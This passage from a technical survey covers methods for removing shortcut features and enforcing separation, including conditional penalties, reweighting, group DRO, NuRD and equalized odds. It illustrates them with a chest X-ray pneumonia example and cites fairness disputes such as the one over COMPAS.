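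The average inside the bracket doesn't involve X or the network, so researchers can estimate it once, before training, from a separate set of examples. During training they only need to penalize the association between φ(X) and the bracket, using kernels to cover a large class of functions g and h. The penalty used by Quinzan and colleagues needs three regressions, two of which must be repeated for every batch because the representation keeps changing.

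Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with the penalty from Quinzan and colleagues and with a simpler one, the generalized covariance measure (GCM), which is based on the correlation between the residuals of the prediction and of V after regressing each on Y. One task was to predict a shape's vertical position in an image while ignoring its horizontal position. When the two positions were linearly related in training, CIRCE and GCM did about equally well on images without that relationship, and both did better than the Quinzan penalty. When the relationship was curved, CIRCE did best and GCM did poorly. On photographs of faces, CIRCE did only slightly better than the Quinzan penalty.

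All three methods can also remove too much. On two simple simulated datasets, they made the predictions almost perfectly invariant, but the mean squared error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.2 on one and from 0.03 to about 1.17 on the other. Pogodin and colleagues scaled the data to a variance of 1, so an error of 1.17 is no better than one would expect from always predicting the average.

As an alternative, Behnam and Wang first remove from two variables what a third can predict, then measure the dependence that remains. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) takes another approach for normally distributed data. It reports that, in simulations where V influenced the features more than Y did, stronger penalties steadily reduced the correlation between the learned features and V given Y.

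Checking afterwards whether a predictor satisfies separation is even harder. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if Y is continuous, a test that keeps its false alarms below a set rate for every possible distribution can't detect any violation more often than that rate. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a variable whose thirtieth decimal digit influences two others. If Y were that variable, and the prediction and V were the other two, the prediction and V would be independent given Y, but any practical test would find them associated.

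For kernel tests, He and colleagues traced the problem to errors in estimating the averages given Y. If those averages were known exactly, a reliable test would exist. A better choice of kernel for Y makes the tests more sensitive to real violations but can produce more false alarms. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) reduces the bias by estimating one of the averages twice, on separate halves of the data, though He and colleagues consider the problem far from solved. They note that CIRCE works well as a training penalty but generally makes a worse test. When Y has only a few discrete classes, as in diagnosing pneumonia, researchers can instead run an ordinary independence test within each class.

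## Removing a known shortcut by reweighting (2021 and 2022)

A conditional penalty compares women with men separately among the sick and the healthy, so each comparison uses only part of the data. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2022, first posted in 2021), Makar, Packer and colleagues reweight the training data so that Y and V become independent, then apply a marginal penalty, which compares all patients at once. Their method needs V recorded for every training case but not for new patients.

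### The idealized distribution

Makar and colleagues use the anticausal graph for pneumonia and consider every hospital whose data differ from the training data only in P(V|Y), the mix of women and men among the sick and among the healthy. A predictor is risk-invariant if its expected loss, or risk, is the same in all of these hospitals. Even a predictor that gives everyone the same score meets this condition, so they look for the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest risk.

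One member of the family is the idealized distribution, in which P(V|Y) = P(V), so sex and pneumonia are unrelated. The best predictor under this distribution is P(Y|X*), because once X* is known, the rest of the image provides information only about the patient's sex, which does not help predict the disease.

This predictor has the same risk in every hospital of the family, because the joint distribution of X* and Y never changes. No other risk-invariant predictor can do better. If one had a lower risk in some hospital, it would also have a lower risk under the idealized distribution, where P(Y|X*) is already the best predictor.

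### Weights for the training data

A researcher rarely has data from the idealized distribution, but can imitate it by giving each training case the weight

u(y,v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y,v).

Each case's weight is how common its combination of label and attribute would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it actually is. In the running example, 30% of patients are sick and 34% are women. If sex and disease were independent, sick women would make up 0.3 × 0.34 = 10.2% of patients. They actually make up 27%, so each sick woman gets a weight of 10.2 / 27, or about 0.38.

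| Group | Patients per 1,000 | Weight | Weighted count | Patients per 100 ambiguous films | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 270 | 0.38 | 102 | 45 | 17 |
| Sick men | 30 | 6.6 | 198 | 5 | 33 |
| Healthy women | 70 | 3.4 | 238 | 5 | 17 |
| Healthy men | 630 | 0.73 | 462 | 45 | 33 |

After weighting, 30% of the women and 30% of the men are ill. Among patients with the ambiguous film, half of each sex are ill, so the best score for that film is 0.5 for both sexes.

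The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but they make training noisy when data is limited, because 30 sick men now carry two thirds of the weight of all sick patients. An error on one of them counts as much as errors on 17 sick women. The 300 sick patients are equivalent to about 67 equally weighted ones by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σu)²/Σu². If women made up 99% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, each sick man would have a weight of about 70. Makar and colleagues derive a bound on the weighted method's error that grows with the largest weight.

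They add a penalty to reduce this noise. Writing φ for the representation and h for the final classifier, training minimizes

Σ_i u_i · ℓ(h(φ(x_i)), y_i) + α · MMD²(φ for women, φ for men),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the MMD uses the same weights as the loss.

Without weights in the MMD, the penalty would penalize the right predictor. In the worked example, that predictor gave women an average score of 0.55 and men 0.17, only because more of the women were ill. In the weighted data, both averages are 0.30. Makar and colleagues prove for a linear model that the best risk-invariant predictor has an unweighted MMD above zero on skewed data. A penalty strict enough to remove the difference therefore also excludes that predictor.

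A network can overfit the penalty, making the MMD small on the training data but not on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore choose the penalty's strength and the kernel's width in two steps. First they compute the weighted MMD on five held-out parts of the data and discard any model whose average MMD differs significantly from zero. Then they choose the best-performing model from the rest. With only five values to test, a model with a large but variable MMD can still pass.

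### How the penalty limits the loss and saves data

A model's risk in any hospital is a weighted average of its losses on the four groups. Changing P(V|Y) only shifts weight between women and men with the same label, so the risk changes little if their losses are similar. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD under the idealized distribution is at most τ, the risk in any other hospital of the family is at most 2τ higher than under that distribution, with each label class contributing at most τ.

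The proof assumes that the representation determines the label exactly, which rules out ambiguous films. Without this assumption, differences between the sexes among sick patients can cancel those among healthy patients. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick women and 10% of healthy women, but 55% of sick men and 25% of healthy men. If 30% of each sex is sick, it flags 34% of women and 34% of men, but it misclassifies 10% of women and 31% of men. The weighted loss discourages such a classifier, but a penalty on the marginal difference in its answers between the sexes would not.

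The argument that the penalty reduces the amount of data needed applies to linear models. Let Δ be the difference between the average image of a woman and that of a man under the idealized distribution. The penalty limits how strongly the model can respond to changes along Δ. The best risk-invariant predictor doesn't respond to sex, so the penalty still allows it while ruling out many other predictors that could fit noise in the data.

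Let B⊥ be the largest extent of the images along Δ, B∥ their largest extent in all other directions, and n the number of cases. Without the penalty, the bound on the model's capacity to fit noise is proportional to √(B∥² + B⊥²)/√n. With the strictest penalty, it is proportional to B∥/√n. If the two extents are equal, the penalized model needs half as many cases to reach the same bound. The reduction is larger when V determines most of the image, as when the background fills most of a photograph. These are upper bounds, so the actual reduction may differ, but they suggest that the penalty can help even when the training data contain no spurious correlation.

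### Results on birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a task built from bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The label is the type of bird and V is the background. When the two matched in 90% of the training images, the full method performed best, especially on test data where the association between bird type and background was very different. In the ablation tests, most of the gain came from the weighted penalty in training and less from the two-step selection.

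The penalty also improved performance when bird and background were unrelated in training, as the theory suggests. This result depended on the 200 land and 300 water backgrounds that Makar and colleagues had picked for clarity. With the full set of backgrounds, many of them hard to identify, no method was clearly better in this setting.

The medical experiment used CheXpert X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the women were sick and 90% of the men were healthy. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

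| Method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss and weighted penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weighted loss only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The penalty adds 0.06 to what weighting alone achieves when the association disappears. But the full method still seems to use sex. A predictor based on X* alone would have the same AUROC in both columns, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. The full method's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

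The conditional penalty's score barely changes, but it is lower than the full method's in both tests. Makar and colleagues attribute the lower score to small training batches. If 10% of the images in a batch of 16 are positive, one of the two comparisons uses only about two images.

Oddly, the network reached an AUROC of only 0.71 with ordinary training, although with this skew, sex alone would give about 0.86 on data like the training set. The 0.71 is an average of five runs with a standard error of 0.06, so it is a weak baseline.

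### Worst groups and balanced data

Other methods use the same four groups without a penalty on the representation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the group that does worst:

minimize over f: max over groups g of E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | g ].

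The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. This protects against any mix of the four groups, including mixes in which pneumonia is more or less common. For models with a convex loss, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the solution is also the best predictor for one particular mix. The prevalence of pneumonia in that mix may differ from its prevalence in any real hospital, so the scores may need recalibrating.

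Group DRO fails when a large network fits every training case, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. One test was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which V is sex and blond men are rare. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO were both 41.1% accurate on the worst test group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

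Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with fixed weights that give every group equal importance. On CelebA and Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with fixed weights was within six percentage points of that with group DRO. On MNLI, where V is the presence of a negation word, it was 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. For neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that produce the group DRO solution.

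An even simpler remedy is to discard cases at random until every group is as small as the smallest. In the pneumonia example, this would keep 30 patients from each group, or 120 of every 1,000. Half of those would be ill, so the scores would need the usual correction for prevalence. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this subsampling with other methods. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and V is the mention of identities such as religion.

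| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal weight for each group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the three methods that use V, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MNLI because few of its sentences contain a negation word. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO.

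Tuning seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. Ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA here, but 47.8% in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, who also tried several settings.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studies classifiers whose boundary depends on the most extreme training points. It proves that discarding data to balance the groups reduces the worst group's error when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group tends to contain more extreme points, so it has more influence on the boundary.

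### Why reweighting can have no effect

When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for subsampling. This is partly because ordinary training tends toward certain solutions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this tendency can produce shortcuts even when a stable feature determines the label.

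In their example, the label y and the attribute v are each −1 or 1, and the features are

x = (10·v, y, 298 columns of random noise).

The second feature is the label itself, so a model could ignore everything else. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which v agreed with y about 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but it classified fewer than 40% of examples correctly on a test set where v agreed with y only 10% of the time.

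The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is large when the model is confident and right. Logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so training continues even after the model classifies every example correctly. On data that a linear model can separate, training approaches the classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights on the features. The shortcut feature is ten times larger than the label feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it changes the margin as much as a weight of 1 on the label feature. The model can then fit the exceptions by memorizing their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, with few enough exceptions, enough noise columns and a large enough shortcut feature, this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the label feature.

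Multiplying the loss of some examples by a positive number does not change which classifier has the smallest weights. Reweighting therefore does not change the end point of training, but subsampling can, because it removes examples. Stopping early or penalizing large weights keeps training from reaching that end point, which is consistent with the results for both reweighting and group DRO.

Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large. One adds λ·f(x)² to the logistic loss, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear example, if there are more examples than features, only a classifier that relies entirely on the label feature gives equal margins. These losses do not require V. With V missing from both the training and validation data, the λ·f(x)² loss reached worst-group accuracy of 70.3% on CelebA, 78.7% on Waterbirds and 67.8%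 on CivilComments, compared with 57.5%, 69.1% and 60.7% for ordinary training. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

The argument applies to tasks where a feature determines the label, as hair colour does. In diagnosing pneumonia, by contrast, an ambiguous X-ray should get a score near 0.5, so there is no reason to give it the same margin as a clear one.

### Detailed attributes and mixed features

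Comparing groups becomes impractical when V takes many values. For ten hospitals, the weighted MMD penalty would need 45 pairwise comparisons. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed a related method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They write the weights as P(y)/P(y|v), another form of the same quantity. A model that predicts the label from V can estimate the denominator, so V can be as detailed as a set of pixels.

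They tested NuRD on X-rays from two collections, with 90% of the pneumonia images from one and 90% of the healthy images from the other. For V they used a four-pixel border around each shrunken image, which contains no signs of pneumonia but carries traces of the image's source. When the association was reversed, NuRD's accuracy was 61%, compared with 37% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. On data like the training set, its accuracy was 75%. The 14-point gap suggests that the network still found traces of the source, perhaps because scanners alter the whole image. On bird photographs, again with the border as V, NuRD raised accuracy after the reversal from 66% to 83%.

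NuRD also addresses features that mix Y and V. Suppose

X₁ = Y − V + noise and X₂ = Y + V + noise.

V cancels in the sum X₁ + X₂. But if X₂ is less noisy than X₁, the best predictor under the idealized distribution gives X₂ more weight, so V doesn't cancel. That predictor can fail when the association between Y and V changes, even with exact reweighting and unlimited data. Makar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that Y affects the input only through features that V does not affect.

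NuRD's penalty requires the representation and the label together to be independent of V in the weighted data. This is stricter than requiring only the representation to be independent of V. The penalty would detect the classifier that flagged 90% of sick women and 55% of sick men, because that classifier's output and the true label together carry information about the patient's sex.

### Missing combinations and missing records

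The weights require overlap, meaning that every combination of Y and V that may occur in a new hospital also occurs in the training data. If the training data included no sick men, P(y,v) would be zero for that group and its weight would be undefined. A predictor that declared every man healthy would make no errors on the men in the data, and no reweighting could reveal the problem. Makar and D'Amour point out that a model can't learn from the data how to behave on combinations the data don't contain. A researcher could train on women alone and assume that the signs of pneumonia carry over to men, but would need sick men to check this.

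If nobody recorded V, a researcher can try to infer where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats its errors as cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and gives those cases more weight in a second round. When V was missing from the validation data too, the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 53.3%, lower than with ordinary training. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) corrupts each input to destroy its meaning and trains a model to predict the label from what is left. That model's predictions then replace P(y|v) in NuRD's weights. The approach works only if the corruption removes the label-relevant features and leaves the shortcut intact.

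Recording V for even part of the data helps, particularly in choosing between models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, without using V, accuracy in the worst group fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for group DRO and 17 for reweighting. They conclude that V matters more in the validation data than in the training data, so a hospital that can record V for only some patients should use those patients' data for validation.

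## Equalized odds and robustness to shift (2022)

Fairness researchers debated separation for several years before anyone used it to make predictors robust. They wanted a rule for treating groups alike, and much of the debate was about how much the rule reduces accuracy. In 2022, Makar and D'Amour connected fairness to robustness by showing that, on anticausal tasks, a predictor that satisfies separation performs equally well however the association between Y and V changes.

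### The dispute over equalized odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. In lending, demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants in every group. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could comply by choosing reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the people who go on to repay. Equalized odds allows the perfect predictor because it compares approval rates only among people with the same outcome.

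A dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, showed that equalized odds can conflict with calibration, another reasonable requirement. The news organization ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated within each race, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending. Among defendants with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

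Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet both requirements only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, m₁ the average score of those who do, and m₀ the average score of those who don't. Equalized odds makes m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its p, so

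p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = p, which rearranges to p·(1 − m₁ + m₀) = m₀.

If p differs between the groups, this can be true in both only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. Then everyone who reoffends has a score of 1, and everyone else has a 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no ratings. Let PPV be the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

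FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false-negative rate were the same for both groups, the false-positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

### Two causal structures behind the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues also described a limitation of their criterion, using two scenarios in which V is −1 or 1. In one, which is in effect anticausal, the label generates a feature such as a driving record and is also associated with V. The most accurate score is the record plus V, but the best score that satisfies equalized odds is the record alone, so equalized odds stops the predictor from using group membership.

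In the other scenario, V is associated with income, and income alone determines the chance of repaying a loan. The most accurate score is income, but it violates equalized odds. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is income minus V, so two people with the same income and the same chance of repaying get different scores if they belong to different groups.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the label, the group and the two scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. No test that uses only these quantities can distinguish the scenarios. The researchers wanted a criterion that needed no causal assumptions, but their example shows that without such assumptions we can't know whether enforcing equalized odds removes a dependence on V or introduces one.

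### The measured cost

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would keep under several criteria, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 with race as V. A lender that used one threshold for everybody would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. Under equalized odds it would earn 80.2%, and under demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds lowers profit because the lender has to classify every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores work worst. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, and the lender would earn 92.8% of the maximum under it.

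Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, made a similar estimate for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, assuming that courts detain 30% of them before trial. They estimated that released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime if false-positive rates had to be equal, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds, and 9% more if detention rates had to be equal. But the rule that minimized violent crime detained 32% of the black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

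Both studies measured the loss in performance in the population the data came from. They did not examine what would happen if the association between group and outcome changed.

### Robustness methods that reduced unfairness

Two experiments on text suggested that robustness and equalized odds might be related. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Madras and colleagues applied invariant risk minimization (IRM) to online comments. The label was whether a comment was toxic, and V was whether it concerned a particular group, such as black people or Muslims. They sampled the comments so that V agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

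For comments about black people, IRM raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% and reduced the equalized odds gap, the average difference in the two error rates, from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points. For comments about mental illness or disability, it improved neither by much. Adragna and colleagues used the test domain to help choose their settings, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice.

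They also found that IRM relied mainly on the length of the comment. When they represented each comment by the average of its word vectors, which carries no information about length, IRM's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Length was a fairly stable predictor in these data, but it doesn't make a comment toxic and might be useless on a site with a strict length limit.

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained networks to give the same answer when similar words replaced the original ones. Their measure of unfairness adds up how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates. On toxic comments, one such method reduced this sum from 0.508 to 0.184, while the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.913. A different method, applied to BERT, reduced it from 0.553 to 0.286 with no loss of AUROC. The measure does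 not include accuracy, so a model that never flagged a comment would score zero, the best possible value.

Neither experiment on comments tests the anticausal case, because people labelled the comments after reading them, so the text caused the label. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also predicted occupations from short biographies, where the label does shape the text. The first method reduced differences in true-positive rates only from 0.131 to 0.127. Adding pairs such as "he" and "she" to the allowed replacements reduced them to 0.104, so robustness to changes in the words that reveal V helped much more than robustness to arbitrary changes in wording.

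### Separation implies risk invariance

Makar and D'Amour explained when fairness and robustness should go together. They used the family of hospitals from the work on reweighting, which differ only in P(V|Y). Let R_vy be a predictor's average loss for patients of sex v with label y. Its risk in hospital t is

R_t = Σ_y P(y) · [ P_t(V=0|y) · R_0y + P_t(V=1|y) · R_1y ].

The four average losses are the same in every hospital because each group's X-rays, such as those of sick women, have the same distribution everywhere. Only the shares P_t(v|y) differ between hospitals. If the predictor satisfies separation, its scores have the same distribution in sick women as in sick men, so R_01 = R_11. The same is true of healthy women and men, so R_00 = R_10. Each bracket is then an average of two equal numbers, so the risk is the same in every hospital.

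This proof doesn't use the label-relevant features X*, so it holds even if sex changes how the disease looks. It requires P(X|Y,V) to stay fixed. In anticausal data, this distribution describes how the image is produced, and we often have good reason to expect that process to be stable. In causal data, a change in the association between Y and V will usually alter P(X|Y,V), unless the change comes only from selecting cases by Y and V.

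Risk invariance does not imply separation, because it requires only equal average losses within each class. Suppose every sick woman gets a score of 0.5, while half of the sick men get 0.8 and the other half 0.3125. The average logarithmic loss is 0.69 for both sexes, so the risk doesn't depend on the mix of sick women and men. But a doctor who treated everyone with a score above 0.6 would treat half of the sick men and none of the sick women.

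The two properties are equivalent for yes-or-no diagnoses if the loss is the error rate. The average loss is then the false-negative rate among sick patients and the false-positive rate among healthy patients. If each rate is the same for both sexes, the predictor satisfies separation.

### The best invariant predictor

The work on reweighting had already identified the best risk-invariant predictor as P(Y=1|X*). Makar and D'Amour add that this predictor satisfies separation, because X* is independent of V given Y. A hospital that wants the best invariant performance can therefore also require separation without losing any of that performance.

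The worked example with the ambiguous film showed one case in which this predictor violates independence. It does so whenever Y and V are associated, provided that its average score differs between sick and healthy patients. Its average score for patients of sex v is

E[f|v] = E[f|Y=1] · P(Y=1|v) + E[f|Y=0] · P(Y=0|v).

The two averages E[f|Y=1] and E[f|Y=0] are the same for both sexes, but the probabilities of being sick and healthy are not. In the running example, 79.4% of the women and 4.5% of the men have pneumonia. Take any predictor that satisfies separation and has an average score of 0.8 for the sick and 0.2 for the healthy. The averages by sex are

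women: 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.206 = 0.68,
men: 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.955 = 0.23.

The gap of 0.45 is the difference in score between sick and healthy patients (0.6) times the difference in prevalence between the sexes (0.75).

The conflict disappears in the idealized distribution, where sex and pneumonia are unrelated. There, the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies independence and separation and is calibrated within each sex. Kleinberg and colleagues had listed this case, in which the groups have equal base rates, as an exception to their theorem.

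### The experiment on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested these results on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies in which the patient either clearly had pneumonia or had no abnormal findings. They left out patients with other lung conditions, some of which look like pneumonia, so the task was easier than real diagnosis. The running example uses their training data.

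They then made six test sets with the same prevalence. Women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the sick, and men made up the same percentage of the healthy. They used these sets to compare ordinary training with three MMD penalties: marginal, conditional, and marginal with the weights from the earlier work.

The ordinary network had the highest AUROC on test data like the training set, but its AUROC also fell the most as the association weakened and reversed. The network with the unweighted marginal penalty learned to use sex in the opposite direction, which evened out the average scores of women and men. The weighted penalty gave a lower AUROC than ordinary training or the conditional penalty on data like the training set, but a higher AUROC on the test sets that differed most from the training set.

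Makar and D'Amour measured robustness as the difference between each network's highest and lowest logarithmic loss across the six test sets. Networks with a smaller difference also had smaller violations of equalized odds. Violations of demographic parity did not follow this pattern, because the unweighted marginal penalty produced a smaller violation than the weighted one but a less robust network.

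The weighted penalty also came closer to equalized odds than the conditional penalty, although only the conditional penalty enforces separation directly. Makar and D'Amour attribute this partly to small batches, as the work on reweighting did. Even a batch of 64 patients contains only about two sick men. The conditional MMD in the training data did not reliably predict its value in new data, while the values for the weighted method were more stable. They suggest comparing the conditional MMD in the training and validation data, and switching to the weighted penalty if the two values differ greatly.

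The experiment supports the theory's predictions about which methods do better, but it is weaker evidence about how much better. The results appear mainly in plots. The error bars come from resampling the test patients, so they leave out variation between training runs. Makar and D'Amour trained 30 networks and list 30 combinations of settings, so each combination probably had only one run. They also created every shift by sampling, which guarantees that P(X|Y,V) stays fixed. It may not stay fixed between two real hospitals, which may differ in their scanners, their patients' other illnesses and the way they diagnose pneumonia.

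Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested the same graph, and departures from it, on handwritten digits. The label Y was whether the digit was large or small, and V was the colour of a band of noise above it. A network trained on data in which Y and V were associated was 93.7% accurate on similar data, but 71.7% accurate when the association disappeared and 38.0% accurate in the worst group. Training on data balanced so that Y and V were independent raised accuracy without the association to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy to 83.6%, and reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.54 to 0.02.

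Balancing failed when the label also influenced the colour, with zero accuracy in the worst group and an equalized odds gap of 0.55. Schrouff and colleagues argue that a conditional penalty still works in theory in this case. This is consistent with the proof that separation gives risk invariance without any assumption about X*. They also added a second irrelevant attribute, a green cross whose position was associated with the label. Balancing on colour alone then gave 55.5% accuracy in the worst group, and they expect a conditional penalty on colour alone to fail as well.

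### Accuracy in the training hospital and elsewhere

The earlier estimates of how much fairness reduces accuracy compared predictors in a single population. In the anticausal case, a comparison across hospitals can give the opposite result. Suppose the only label-relevant feature is a sign that appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people of both sexes. In the running example's training data, the rule with the fewest errors diagnoses pneumonia only in women with the sign. The best risk-invariant rule diagnoses it in everyone with the sign, and it satisfies separation. The table shows the percentage of patients each rule misclassifies, with prevalence fixed at 30%.

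| Women among the sick / the healthy | Sign and sex | Sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10%, as in training | 9.8 | 20 |
| 63% / 37% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% / 50% | 25 | 20 |
| 10% / 90% | 40.2 | 20 |

Enforcing separation lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points in the training hospital. This loss disappears once women make up only 63% of the sick and 37% of the healthy, and when the association is fully reversed, separation reduces error by about 20 points. Makar and D'Amour therefore argue that a hospital can have a reason to enforce separation even if it cares only about performance.

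That reason no longer applies if people use the predictor only where the association stays close to its training value. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) likewise proved limits on what fair representations can achieve when the test data match the training data.

The results also don't remove the drawbacks of equalized odds that researchers found in lending and criminal justice. People repay a loan or commit another crime after a lender or court records the features, so the label can't have caused them. These tasks are closer to the income scenario, where equalized odds makes a predictor depend on V. Veitch and colleagues showed that in some causal tasks, a predictor that ignores V satisfies independence instead of equalized odds.

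### What remains an ethical judgement

The rule based on sign and sex makes half as many errors in the training hospital, but it misses every sick man there. Whether fewer total errors justify missing these men is an ethical question, and a forecast of how the association will change can't settle it.

Separation can also mean ignoring useful information about a patient. In the training hospital, 90% of the women with the ambiguous film have pneumonia, but a predictor based on X* gives them a score of 0.5. If women are overrepresented among the sick only because of how the dataset was assembled, 0.5 is the better score for patients elsewhere. If the disease really is more common in women, a doctor may have good reason to take sex into account. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes treating fairness as a problem of shift, in which the fairest model performs best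 on data without the unfair causal pathways. A subject expert still has to decide which pathways are unfair.

Unequal error rates don't always show that a model is at fault. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, including D'Amour, examined six ways in which groups can differ. The most accurate predictor is guaranteed to satisfy separation in only one of them, where the groups differ in prevalence but have the same P(X|Y). Even then, the guarantee holds only if the predictor doesn't use group membership. If a heart condition is harder to recognize in children's electrocardiograms than in adults', even the best predictor will make more errors on children, and equalizing the error rates would require making the predictor worse for adults.

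Equal error rates can also hide unfairness if the recorded labels are wrong. If doctors overlooked pneumonia more often in women, a model could satisfy equalized odds on the recorded diagnoses while repeating the doctors' mistakes. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the label was measured, and treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination.

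The harm from an error also depends on what people do with the prediction. Chouldechova points out that a high-risk rating can lead to a longer sentence in one setting and extra support in another. A higher false-positive rate disadvantages a group in the first setting but may benefit it in the second.

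## Counterfactual fairness and the group measures it implies (from 2023)

Equalized odds compares groups. Someone whose bank refuses a loan may ask a more personal question, which is whether the answer would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a criterion. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

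P( f_v(U) = y | X=x, V=v ) = P( f_v′(U) = y | X=x, V=v ).

U stands for background factors that none of the recorded variables influence, and f_v′(U) is the prediction this person would have received if V had been v′. To calculate it, we infer U from the person's record, set V to v′, and recompute everything that V influences.

Leaving V out of the inputs doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that looks only at the car overcharges members of that race, but one that also knows the driver's race can allow for the preference when estimating how aggressive the driver is.

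Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex influence entrance scores and earlier grades, and used only the part of those scores and grades that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 when they used all the features.

Fawkes and Evans showed that counterfactual fairness is the same condition as counterfactual invariance for a predictor that uses only the observed features. Nobody can check this condition directly, because we observe each person with only one value of V. Even an experiment that could assign V at random would reveal only each group's rates, and the X-ray marker example showed that these can be equal even when changing V changes every individual's prediction.

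### Three sources of bias and three measures

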